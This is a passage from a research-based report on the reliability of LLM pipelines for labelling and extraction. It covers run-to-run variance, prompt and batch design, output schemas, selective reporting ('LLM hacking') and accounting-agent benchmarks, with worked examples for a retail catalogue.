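| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the first four models still wrote identical database queries every time, but their consistency on questions about annual reports fell to between 25% and 88%. The perfect scores are uncertain because there were few runs. Even when all 16 outputs are identical, the 95% interval for the true consistency rate extends down to 81%.

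Khatchadourian and Franco go too far in concluding that larger models are inherently less repeatable and in recommending models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Only one of their models had 120 billion parameters, and it differs from the others in more than size. Fu and colleagues found similar noise in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern for multiple-choice questions asked ten times each at temperatures from 0.3 to 1. A model counted as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 94–98% of questions, compared with 50–79% for Llama-3-8B-instruct.

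Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 predict how chief financial officers (CFOs) would rate their optimism about the US economy in a survey, on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt described the CFO's company and, where possible, included the CFO's earlier answers. They made three identical calls for each of 6,075 real responses. Differences between repeats accounted for only about 4% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from differences between responses. The three scores for a response had an average standard deviation of 2.2 points, and averaging them raised the reliability from 0.958 to 0.985.

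The reliability is high partly because the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. If the responses had differed by only about 3 points, the same noise would have made up roughly half of the variance. All the calls came from a single set of runs that began in April 2026. Graham and colleagues warn that a later run would probably give different numbers, because the vendor can change the model behind the name "gpt-5.4" without notice.

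Results vary more between runs when the task is less constrained. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) describes two runs of the same job, in which a GPT-5 model invented economic crises for testing investment portfolios. Across 836 matched scenarios, only 53–58% of the individual shocks to growth, inflation and interest rates were the same in both runs. One interest-rate shock differed by 3.8 percentage points. The averages hardly changed (mean growth was −2.635% in one run and −2.642% in the other), so an analyst could rely on the average from a single run but not on any particular scenario.

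Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, found similar behavior in newer models. Liu gave AI agents simulated investment returns and let them write and run their own analyses to decide whether they could beat a simple forecast. When the data contained no signal, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly reported that it could beat the forecast in 16% of 110 samples, and in 20% when Liu ran them again. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 44% and 41%. The totals were fairly similar between runs, but when agents analyzed the same 40 samples three times, all three conclusions matched for only 70–85% of the samples. Differences between repeats made up 26–46% of the variance, compared with 4% for the CFO scores.

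### One data analysis, ten times over

Cui and Alexander had six models write code to analyze 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The task was to combine 12 yearly files, mark reappointments, calculate reappointment rates by organization and year, fit a regression and draw a chart. The researchers tested the models at different temperatures and with two styles of prompt, for a total of 48 configurations, and ran each configuration ten times.

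When the code ran, its output files nearly always had the right columns, data types and ranges of values, so a validator would have accepted them. The results still differed between runs of the same configuration, even at temperature zero. The estimated regression slope varied in size and even in sign. Most runs showed no statistically significant relationship, which matched a human analyst's finding, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion.

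The estimates formed clusters, which suggests that the scripts differed in a few choices. The task description left some details open, and the scripts differed in how they sorted tied records and whether they kept rows with no organization name. These choices affected which appointments counted as reappointments and which rows entered the regression.

A company can remove this kind of variance by using one saved script for every run. But if the script handles missing names badly, every run will contain the same systematic error.

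### Which jobs repeat well

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they define a difference. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, the text changed on 60% of the problems, but the answer changed on 2.5%. Khatchadourian and Franco compared whole texts, so they would have counted a reworded summary as a failure even if its facts were the same. The Amazon team counted product attribute values as equal if they had the same meaning, and found about 93% agreement.

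Longer outputs are also more likely to differ between runs. If every token has an independent 0.1% chance of flipping, a five-token label stays identical 99.5% of the time and a 1,000-token report only 37% of the time. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, so even a short label can involve a long output. On 30 competition problems, Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy varied across hardware set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a small reasoning model and 1.7 points for a comparable model without reasoning. One changed answer in a set that small changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

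Short classifications are usually consistent from run to run. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports ten runs on 100 samples for each of two classification tasks, with average kappas of 0.885 and 0.760. Answers to factual questions also tend to vary less than answers that require judgment. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. Answers about which data and sources the paper used had an average similarity score of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for all questions. These scores reflect wording as well as content, so they don't show how many facts changed.

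*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) found that stability over three runs differed more between model families than between types of task, and that results on some fairly simple extraction tasks were unstable. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5-9B were the steadiest of the open models, while MiniMax-M2.5 varied most, despite strong scores in single runs. A retailer therefore has to test the model it plans to use, because it cannot infer the model's stability from the task alone.

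In marketing, sorting comments into fixed categories is a short classification task, but asking a chatbot to recommend a product is open-ended. Suppose a manufacturer asks a chatbot for the best espresso machine ten times and its brand appears in six of the answers. The 95% confidence interval for the brand's true share of answers runs from 31% to 83%. If the brand appears in 60 of 100 answers, the interval narrows to between 50% and 69%. A single answer is therefore very weak evidence of how often the chatbot recommends the brand, and even 100 answers cover only one wording of the question in one period.

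Repeated calls can also make a commercial service look steadier than it is, because the service may store earlier answers and return them when a question is repeated. Partly for this reason, Pinhanez and colleagues chose open models that they could run themselves. A bug in the service can have the opposite effect and add variation that does not come from the model.

### Repeatable and wrong

In the peer-review study, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same answers in all ten runs of one task, for a kappa of 1, but its accuracy was 31%. Pinhanez and colleagues also found consistent but wrong answers, on a larger scale. At a temperature of 0.3, the older Mixtral-8x7B was consistent on 99% of the questions in a general-knowledge test and consistently wrong on 29% of all questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 98% and 18%.

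The CFO scores, too, were far more repeatable than accurate. Only 4% of their variance was noise between calls, but they explained only 27% of the variance in the CFOs' actual answers. Averaging more calls could improve accuracy only slightly, because the average of three was already almost free of noise.

A majority vote over several runs cannot correct such repeated mistakes either. In the peer-review study, a vote over ten runs beat a single run in only 14 of 64 combinations of task, model and prompting method. The average gain was less than 0.3 percentage points, and voting required ten times as many calls.

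## Changing the prompt, the rules or the number of records per call

An experimenter can measure how much a result depends on a pipeline's design by keeping the records fixed, changing one choice that the builder could reasonably have made differently, and comparing the results. Repeated runs cannot show this because they all use the same design. The comparison also works without reference labels.

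Running both versions on the same records makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the retailer uses two versions of a prompt to find complaints in 1,000 customer reviews. The new version labels 70 more reviews as complaints and removes the label from 30 others, so the share labelled as complaints rises from 30% to 34%. The standard error of this difference is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.1 if each version had its own sample of 1,000 reviews. Some of these 100 labels might also have changed if the retailer had run the old prompt twice, so it needs to run the old prompt again as a baseline.

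Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 designs, which differed in whether the model judged the two properties together or separately (and in which order), whether a prompt held one tweet or six, and whether it asked for a confidence score. Three runs of the same model and design agreed closely (median kappa 0.91), but agreement between designs was lower (median kappa 0.76). The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design.

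A normal margin of error omits most of this variation. For hate speech, the 95% margin was ±1.7 percentage points from sampling alone and only ±1.8 with run-to-run variance included. Adding the choice of design raised it to ±11.4, and adding the choice of model raised it further to ±17.7.

A correction learned on one model may not work on another. Putting six tweets in a prompt raised the share labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Hate speech is a matter of judgment, and human labels of the same tweets also varied with the design of the questionnaire, though only about half as much as the models' labels did. Results for a factual field such as tank capacity should vary less.

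### Many records in one prompt

Companies put several records in one prompt to avoid paying for the same instructions to be repeated in every call. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* that labelling 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls with one text and one variable per call. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each call reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts the cost by over 80%.

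*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested how many items a model can handle in one prompt. In March 2026, the researchers gave 16 models eight easy tasks, such as counting the positive film reviews in a list or adding up the answers to arithmetic problems. The models first handled the items one at a time, usually 2,500 per task, and the researchers kept only the items that every model got right. They then put 2 to 2,000 of these items in a prompt, with five random selections for each size, and asked for a total. The news article task stopped at 200 items because the articles were longer. A run succeeded only if the total was exactly right.

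Success rates fell slowly at first and then sharply as the number of items grew. With fewer than 50 items, they were above 60% on every task except arithmetic. All models did noticeably worse above 200 items, none exceeded 40% at 1,000, and all were below 20% at 2,000. Averaged over all tasks and sizes, GPT-5 succeeded in 81.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60.3% and Qwen3-Instruct in 37.9%.

The number of items mattered more to success rates than the length of the text. When Chen and colleagues padded each item with irrelevant sentences, the average item grew from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates hardly changed. Success rates had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. Among runs with the same number of items, length had no statistically significant correlation with success. Chen and colleagues did not test extremely long inputs, where length might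 matter more.

In a variant with 12 of the cheaper models, each model had to answer every item before giving the total. Unparseable output became much more common above 200 items and affected nearly 30% of runs at 2,000 items. The limit of 20,000 output tokens may explain some of this, since 2,000 answers of ten tokens each would use all of it. The model left out some of the items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and it suggested splitting the job into batches in only 27 of those.

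The exact totals could have collapsed even if most individual answers were right. If each item has an independent 0.1% chance of error and errors never cancel, the total for n items is correct with probability 0.999ⁿ, the same formula as for chains of steps.

| Items in the prompt | Chance of an exact total |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98% |
| 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |

A model that classifies 99.9% of items correctly would therefore show a similar decline and collapse. In a count of positive reviews, a false positive can cancel a false negative. If the two errors are equally likely, the chance of an exactly correct count at 2,000 items rises to about 31%.

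The item-by-item answers show that some models did much worse than a 0.1% error rate, at which a list of 2,000 items would contain two errors on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 5.5 wrong items per failed run, and Grok 4 Fast had 117. In other runs, the model got every item right but gave the wrong total. A pipeline can avoid that mistake by storing one label per record and counting the labels in code.

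### Comparison with one record per call

Large prompts looked much safer when Pipal and colleagues scored individual labels instead of totals. They had eight models label 3,962 tweets, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. At 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy compared with one tweet per prompt. Above 100, the results varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at the largest sizes, where many of their answers could not be parsed.

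Asking for several variables at once had a similar effect. With 25 tweets per prompt, going from one variable to ten lowered scores by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. Going to 25 variables lowered them by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven of the models and by 15.5 points for GPT-5-nano. A prompt of the same length with only four variables did not cause this extra loss, so it came from the number of questions, not the amount of text. The catalogue's four attributes are well within the safer range, although product listings are longer than tweets.

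Larger batches sometimes improve accuracy. For several models, accuracy at sorting tweets by topic rose with batch size, possibly because the other tweets show the model what the categories look like. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), which tested the older models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, found that some larger batch size was more accurate than one text per call in more than half of its configurations.

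An average over tasks can hide a severe failure on one of them. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), putting ten items in a prompt changed the models' mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only −0.025 to +0.010. But Gemma 4 26B returned unusable output for 72% of items on one task, and in a separate test GPT-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of items on another task.

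Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual labels change. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) split 2,000 items into random batches of 25, then reshuffled them into new batches. For five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, reshuffling changed 11–22% of decisions about whether a comment was harmful or a student's answer was correct. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction changed far fewer. The models' overall ability to separate the two classes was almost the same as with one item per call. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, reshuffling changed 6–15% of decisions. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, it changed only 2.9–3.9% of the smaller models' decisions.

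Qwen3-4B graded a student's answer as correct, with a probability of 97%, when the answer was alone in the prompt. It graded the same answer as partially correct in two random batches and as correct in a third. When a model writes the twelfth grade in a batch, its context already contains 24 other answers and eleven grades. Decisions changed when Xie and Alanwar replaced either the other answers or the earlier grades with those from another batch.

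Voting does not fully solve this. In 8.4–17.8% of cases, a majority vote over 15 random batches still disagreed with the decision the model made when it saw the item alone. Xie and Alanwar recommend putting ambiguous items in their own prompts. Most of the extra cost can be recovered if the service stores and reuses the processed instructions. Xie and Alanwar did not test the largest commercial models.

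A model can also attach correct values to the wrong record. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, gave models 48 complete records to arrange in nested JSON, which a simple program can do perfectly. In one test, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Most of the misplaced values that the researchers could trace had moved with the rest of their record. In a catalogue, this could put all four attributes of one espresso machine under another machine's product number, and a validator would accept the result.

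The larger Gemma 4 31B got 23 of 24 such tests completely right, but only 12 of 24 when the structure was deeper. Sorting the input in the order of the output and writing each record as a separate entry with its full location, instead of nesting it, together fixed the problem for three smaller models in every new test.

### Prompt wording

Early studies found that wording and layout had very large effects. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), one study found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That figure is an extreme case from older models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changes in spacing still lower scores by several points, and that leading commercial models are affected too.

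Rewording can also change how often a label appears. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared versions of one annotation prompt that were meant to be equivalent. Rearranging the clauses changed the result by 8 to 28 points relative to the other versions. Replacing words with synonyms changed it by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Some of this sensitivity comes from instructions that leave the task undefined. If the retailer asks which products are "suitable for camping", it's unclear whether a coffee maker that plugs into a car counts, and a slight rewording may change the answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 models and three trained human coders. The models disagreed most on texts that the humans also disagreed on, and clearer instructions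 reduced disagreement among both the humans and the more capable models.

### Output format and schema

Asking a model for a structured format such as JSON can make its answers less accurate. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with JSON and three other formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format by constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. For the open models, answering in free text first and converting the answer in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy.

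Requiring structured output may also make the best models do worse on harder problems. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on competition mathematics when it had to give structured output. Copying a tank capacity from a listing takes much less reasoning, so these losses probably overstate the risk for a catalogue.

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding itself does harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that earlier comparisons also changed the prompt or the expected format. When they kept both the same, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation across their open models. They also give a mathematical argument. The constraint rescales the probabilities of the permitted continuations so that they add up to 1, which gives

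probability of the correct answer with the constraint = p / Z,

where p is its probability without the constraint. Z is the probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens, multiplied over every step of the correct answer. Since Z is at most 1, the constraint cannot make the correct answer less likely.

Suppose a model gives "Conical Burr" a probability of 60%, "Flat Burr" 30%, and sentences that break the format 10%. If the constraint removes the sentences at the first token, the correct answer, "Conical Burr", rises to 66.7% and "Flat Burr" rises to 33.3%. The pipeline gets more correct values but also more silent failures, because some answers that the parser would have rejected are now correctly formatted but wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this in small models.

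The argument holds only if the schema permits the correct answer and the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same. If the list of grinder types omits blade grinders, a machine with one must get a wrong label or none. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing the format lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Even the name of an output field can affect accuracy, because the model generates the name before the value. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) replaced the field name "steps" with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On school mathematics questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% and lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. Both are small, older models.

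### Changing the rules while the answers stay the same

Changing the rules applied to models' answers can change a result even when the answers stay the same. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) stored four models' answers about which economic shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis or COVID-19, had affected a company according to its annual report, and then applied different rules to them. One rule determined whether to count only the Risk Factors section or also the description of the business and management's discussion of results. Another determined whether to count only 42 named events or also a residual category for other shocks.

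The table shows the results for Gemma 4 26B on 8,987 filings. The last column is the percentage-point difference in the rate of financial distress between flagged and unflagged companies, after controlling for year, industry and the length of the Risk Factors section.

| Sections | Labels counted | Filings flagged | Difference in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Factors | Named events | 33.7% | −3.0 |
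| All three | Named events | 45.6% | −2.1 |
| Risk Factors | Named and other | 69.0% | 0.0 |
| All three | Named and other | 89.4% | +5.3 |

An analyst would conclude from the first row that companies exposed to shocks were in distress less often, and from the last row that they were in distress more often. The sign reversed for all four models, but the change was statistically detectable for only two. For Gemma 4 26B, the change was no longer detectable after Gun removed "other" records that mentioned problems such as bankruptcy, dropped filings with almost no text under Risk Factors, and controlled for the length of all three sections.

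The four percentages measure different things, and the phrase "exposed to a shock" does not determine which is right. The named events are probably the safer choice because two LLM judges accepted records with those labels more often, although no one had checked the judges against human readers.

Two rules can also give similar totals but select different companies. Having Gemma 4 31B read the two extra sections added 15.0% of filings under the narrow label rule and 15.8% under the broad one. Only a third of the filings added under either rule were added under both.

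The rule for rejecting answers also affects how many are kept. For the filing of the chip maker Skyworks, a model gave 32 quotations for risk factors, and four failed an automatic check. The pipeline therefore rejected the whole response, including the answers about shocks, which had passed their own checks. Under this rule, 77.6% of the available Risk Factors sections had accepted answers from all four models. Judging each output separately raised the figure to 98.6% for current and past shocks.

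The all-or-nothing rule rejected older sections more often. When sections with almost no text are excluded, it kept 75% of sections overall but only 61% of those filed before 2010. An analyst who treated the missing answers as "no shock" could find an increase in shocks over time that came partly from the rejection rule. In the catalogue, the same kind of rule would discard a correct brew type, pump pressure and grinder type because the tank capacity had no unit.

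### LLM hacking

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for cases where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads, accidentally or deliberately, to a wrong statistical conclusion. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. The resulting 13 million labels were used to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely than others to describe content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, the study ran one regression with the reference labels and one with the model's labels, then compared the conclusions at the 5% significance level, counting three outcomes as wrong.

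| Error | With reference labels | With the model's labels | Rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26.3% |
| Type II | Significant difference | No significant difference | 31.7% |
| Type S | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% |

The overall risk is

(Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2,

which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the reference labels. It was 31% for GPT-4o, the best model, and about 50% for models with 1 billion parameters. Random labels would have given 53%. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by an average of 41% for GPT-4o and 77% for the worst model.

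Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. In 94.4% of cases where the reference labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, it was still possible to create or hide a difference in about 70% of cases. A marketing team that tries ten prompts and reports the one that shows fewer complaints from its new campaign is selecting a result in the same way, perhaps without realizing it.

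The 31% figure comes from hypotheses the researchers generated themselves, about half of them by splitting texts on a keyword, so it doesn't measure the share of published findings that are wrong. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. Errors were most common when the result was close to the significance threshold, where a few different labels can change the conclusion. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

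Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that their regression explained. This may be consistent with the large effects of wording, because they measured only whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was. The regression also controlled for labelling accuracy, which already reflects part of a prompt's effect, and explained only 15% of the variation overall.

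One recommendation is to choose models and prompts in advance and report the results of every combination tested, since human labels and statistical corrections reduce some errors but increase others. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the plan for a model that has not yet been released, so that nobody can choose the prompt based on that model's results.

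### Choices that nobody varied

These experiments measure only the effects of the choices they vary. Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of their instructions constant and did not test different examples or step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues used one prompt template for all tasks. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten yes/no choices give 1,024 different pipelines.

When Gun's pipeline rejected a response, it queried the model again and stored only the latest answer. A valid answer about shocks from an earlier attempt may therefore be lost, and no rule applied later to the stored answers can recover it.

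A result that stays the same across many designs can still be wrong. In the study by Reiter and colleagues, the models' median agreement with the majority of human labels was 0.54, well below their agreement with themselves across designs. In Gun's covenant study, comparing the four models could not reveal the missed covenant levels because all four worked under the same pipeline rules. If a retailer's pipeline cuts off the last bullet point of every long listing, every prompt, schema and batch size the retailer tests will miss the tank capacities stated there.

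## Tests with known answers: labelled data and planted errors

An experimenter who knows the right answers can find errors that every version of a pipeline shares. People can label real records to provide those answers, or the experimenter can plant errors in correct data and count how many the checks catch.

### Errors of scale, period, entity and calculation

Suppose a company's annual report gives its revenue as 4,215 in a table headed "in thousands of dollars". If the pipeline misses the heading, it stores $4,215 instead of $4,215,000. A minimum value for revenue would catch this error, but a minimum would not work for legal costs, because they may be $4,000 at one company and $4 million at another.

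A model can also cite a figure from the wrong period. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models manage the finances of a simulated company month by month. In month 27, GPT-5.4 justified a decision by citing the previous month's cash balance of $37.4 million, when the company now had $34.4 million. The model had not looked up the balance that month, and it had used no tools in 15 of the previous 26 months.

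An entity error assigns one company's figure to another, such as swapping two airlines' fuel costs when comparing them. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about US company filings. Accuracy was 18.60% lower on questions that followed one company over several years than on questions about a single passage, and models tended to mix up the years. It was 14.35% lower on questions that compared companies, which models tended to mix up. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, also screened the questions and helped score the answers, which may have favoured them.

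A pipeline can combine correct figures in the wrong way. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets. Some agents that were given a monthly salary and a bi-weekly payment schedule paid the full monthly salary twice a month. A simple rule that checks whether parts add up to their total would miss this error, because the doubled salaries still add up to the doubled payroll. Such a rule can catch an example from *FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which total cash is $100 million but its parts add up to only $95 million.

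Better models make fewer technical mistakes, so misread instructions and poor professional judgement account for a larger share of their remaining errors. In *MBABench-2.0*, these caused 85% of the erroneous attempts by Claude and GPT agents, and mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The Claude and GPT agents built their spreadsheets much more reliably but misread instructions about as often. Unlike broken formulas, which often produce error messages, misread instructions usually produce none.

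### Bookkeeping over a year and over a month

In 2025, the research team Penrose gave leading models a year of financial data from a real software company and had them close the books every month, which means recording all transactions, checking them against other records and settling the balances. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Adding a 1% error each month would produce only about a 13% error over a year, so the models probably did worse in later months than in the first. They sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data and then struggled to correct them. Eventually they gave up on corrections, which introduced further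 errors.

The closest tests from 2026 cover a single month or quarter, so they don't show whether current models would still accumulate errors over a year. Most come from companies with something to sell. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a vendor benchmark from Mercor, which licenses datasets for AI, and its project partner, Ramp. The benchmark has 160 tasks in ten fictional companies, each shown as it stood at the end of a month. For each task, a model must find the right files (7.5 on average) and produce an answer that meets an average of 13.7 criteria. The designers also planted contradictions between documents.

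In July 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Each model tried each task eight times, and no model completely solved more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once or more than 2.6% all eight times. Partial success is risky in bookkeeping because one wrong entry can make an otherwise correct set of accounts wrong.

The 2.6% is partly a result of grading errors. The grader was a language model, and it wrongly failed 21 of 820 criteria that human experts considered met. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with 13.7 criteria would get full marks only about 70% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all get full marks only about 6% of the time. The grader probably repeats its errors on the same criteria, so a perfect model would score higher than 6%, but still well below 100%. Grading errors cannot explain why the best model met only 56.4%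 of the criteria.

The score also depends on how much the user spends. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, Fable 5 scored 11.8% with a budget of $1 per task and 56.4% with a budget of $50, of which it used about $32. A company that processes a million records can rarely spend that much on each one. Mercor attributes about 70% of the top three models' failures to reasoning. For example, a model may find a discrepancy early but omit it from its final journal entry.

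By late November 2026, the top score on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* had risen to 71.5%. The benchmark had been cut to 100 tasks by then, so better models may explain only part of the increase.

Current models outperform people on simpler, clearly defined tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), another vendor study from Mercor, gave 12 licensed accountants simplified versions of four of these tasks. The accountants scored about 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the accountants, who could not ask colleagues for help and did not know the companies. The designers had also originally filled the tasks with easily overlooked details. The task designers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30%.

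A model's score can vary widely between benchmarks, and even between versions of the same one. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tests models on 101 questions. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (Abaza, 2026) reports the company's August results. Grok 4.5 came first with 84.2%, while Claude Opus 5, which got everything right in Barton's study, scored 72.3%. With so few questions, the 95% interval for Grok's score runs from about 76% to 90%, and its lead over third place amounts to one question. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% in August but only 38.6% in an earlier table, DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026). Abaza does not explain the change, but since the model name is the same, a difference that large probably comes from the test set-up.

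Results on real transactions have also improved. In 2025, according to Public Accountant, the accounting software vendor Digits tested 19 models on 17,792 small-business transactions, and no general-purpose model classified more than 70% correctly. In a later post about its benchmark, Digits asks what sets its own product apart if the best general models can match human accuracy "out of the box".

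In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, a vendor test from Vineyard Finance, Kurkiewicz (2026) had GLM 5.2 enter the company's own books for one quarter. The model recorded 59 transactions in 68 minutes, and its net sales tax figure was within 7 pence of that in the human-prepared return. A correct net figure does not prove every entry right, because errors can cancel out and an expense in the wrong category may carry the same tax. The model also received written notes on circumstances that the invoices and bank records did not explain.

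An independent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 59 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57.

### How the matching rule changes a score

For a product attribute, the known answer is a short text such as "67 oz". The scorer needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches, and the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older low-cost models, extract the brand, color, size and material of 200 products. They used four prompts per model, which gave 6,400 predictions. The labels came from MAVE, a large public dataset of product attributes.

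Their measure is F1:

precision = correct values / values the model returned

recall = correct values / values in the labels

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if the labels contain 100 grinder types and a model returns 80, of which 60 are correct, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 66.7%. The average F1 scores in Dwivedi and Soni's results equal accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

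The exact rule requires the same text, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. The loose rule slides the shorter text along the longer one and looks for the best fit. At each position, it counts the edits (inserted, deleted or replaced characters) needed to make the two pieces identical. The similarity is

100 × (1 − edits / length of the shorter text),

and the rule accepts a value if the similarity is at least 80. Under both rules, an empty answer is correct if the label is empty too.

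Switching from the exact to the loose rule raised the average score from 0.496 to 0.617 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.513 to 0.622 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the loose rule, the two models differed by only 0.005. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the evaluation method matters far more than the choice of model, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from two models of a similar class. Under the exact rule, the gap between the models grew to 0.061 when the prompt included three labelled examples, perhaps because the examples showed Gemini how the labels were formatted.

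Dwivedi and Soni also report that 23.2% of the apparent errors were really noise in the labels. Of the 3,172 predictions that failed the exact matching rule, 737 passed the loose one, and they count all 737 as correct. The 23.2% is not the share of labels that are wrong, because each of the 800 labels was compared with eight predictions, so one awkwardly worded label could account for up to eight of the 737.

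A loose match can also be wrong. The table applies the formula to the espresso machine from the catalogue. The exact rule would reject all five values.

| Label | Model's value | Similarity | Loose rule | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 oz | 67 ounces | 80 | Accepts | Yes |
| 67 oz | 57 oz | 80 | Accepts | No |
| 15 bars | 5 bars | 100 | Accepts | No |
| Semi-Automatic | Automatic | 100 | Accepts | No |
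| 67 oz | 2 litres | 0 | Rejects | Yes, after rounding |

Dwivedi and Soni examined 50 "representative" cases among the 737 and judged all of them correct. If the 50 were a random sample, at most about 7% of the 737 would be wrong, but representative examples may not be random. Their standard also seems lenient. In one published example, they accepted "Purple and silver" where the label is "Purple", although a shopper looking for purple may not want a two-colored product.

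A retailer can avoid many of these mistakes by using a different rule for each attribute. It can convert capacities to one unit before comparing them, and require an exact match for brew types from a fixed list. For free text such as materials, someone has to judge whether "steel" is an acceptable answer for "stainless steel".

### Labels that depend on judgement

Labels are less certain in marketing, where they often record a reader's opinion of a comment. In Reiter and colleagues' study of tweets, the human labels changed with the design of the questionnaire. A test on such data measures agreement with the readers who labelled it, under the instructions they were given.

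Suppose a company tests a model on customer comments labelled as complaints or not. If the model is right with probability a, the label is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then

measured accuracy = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

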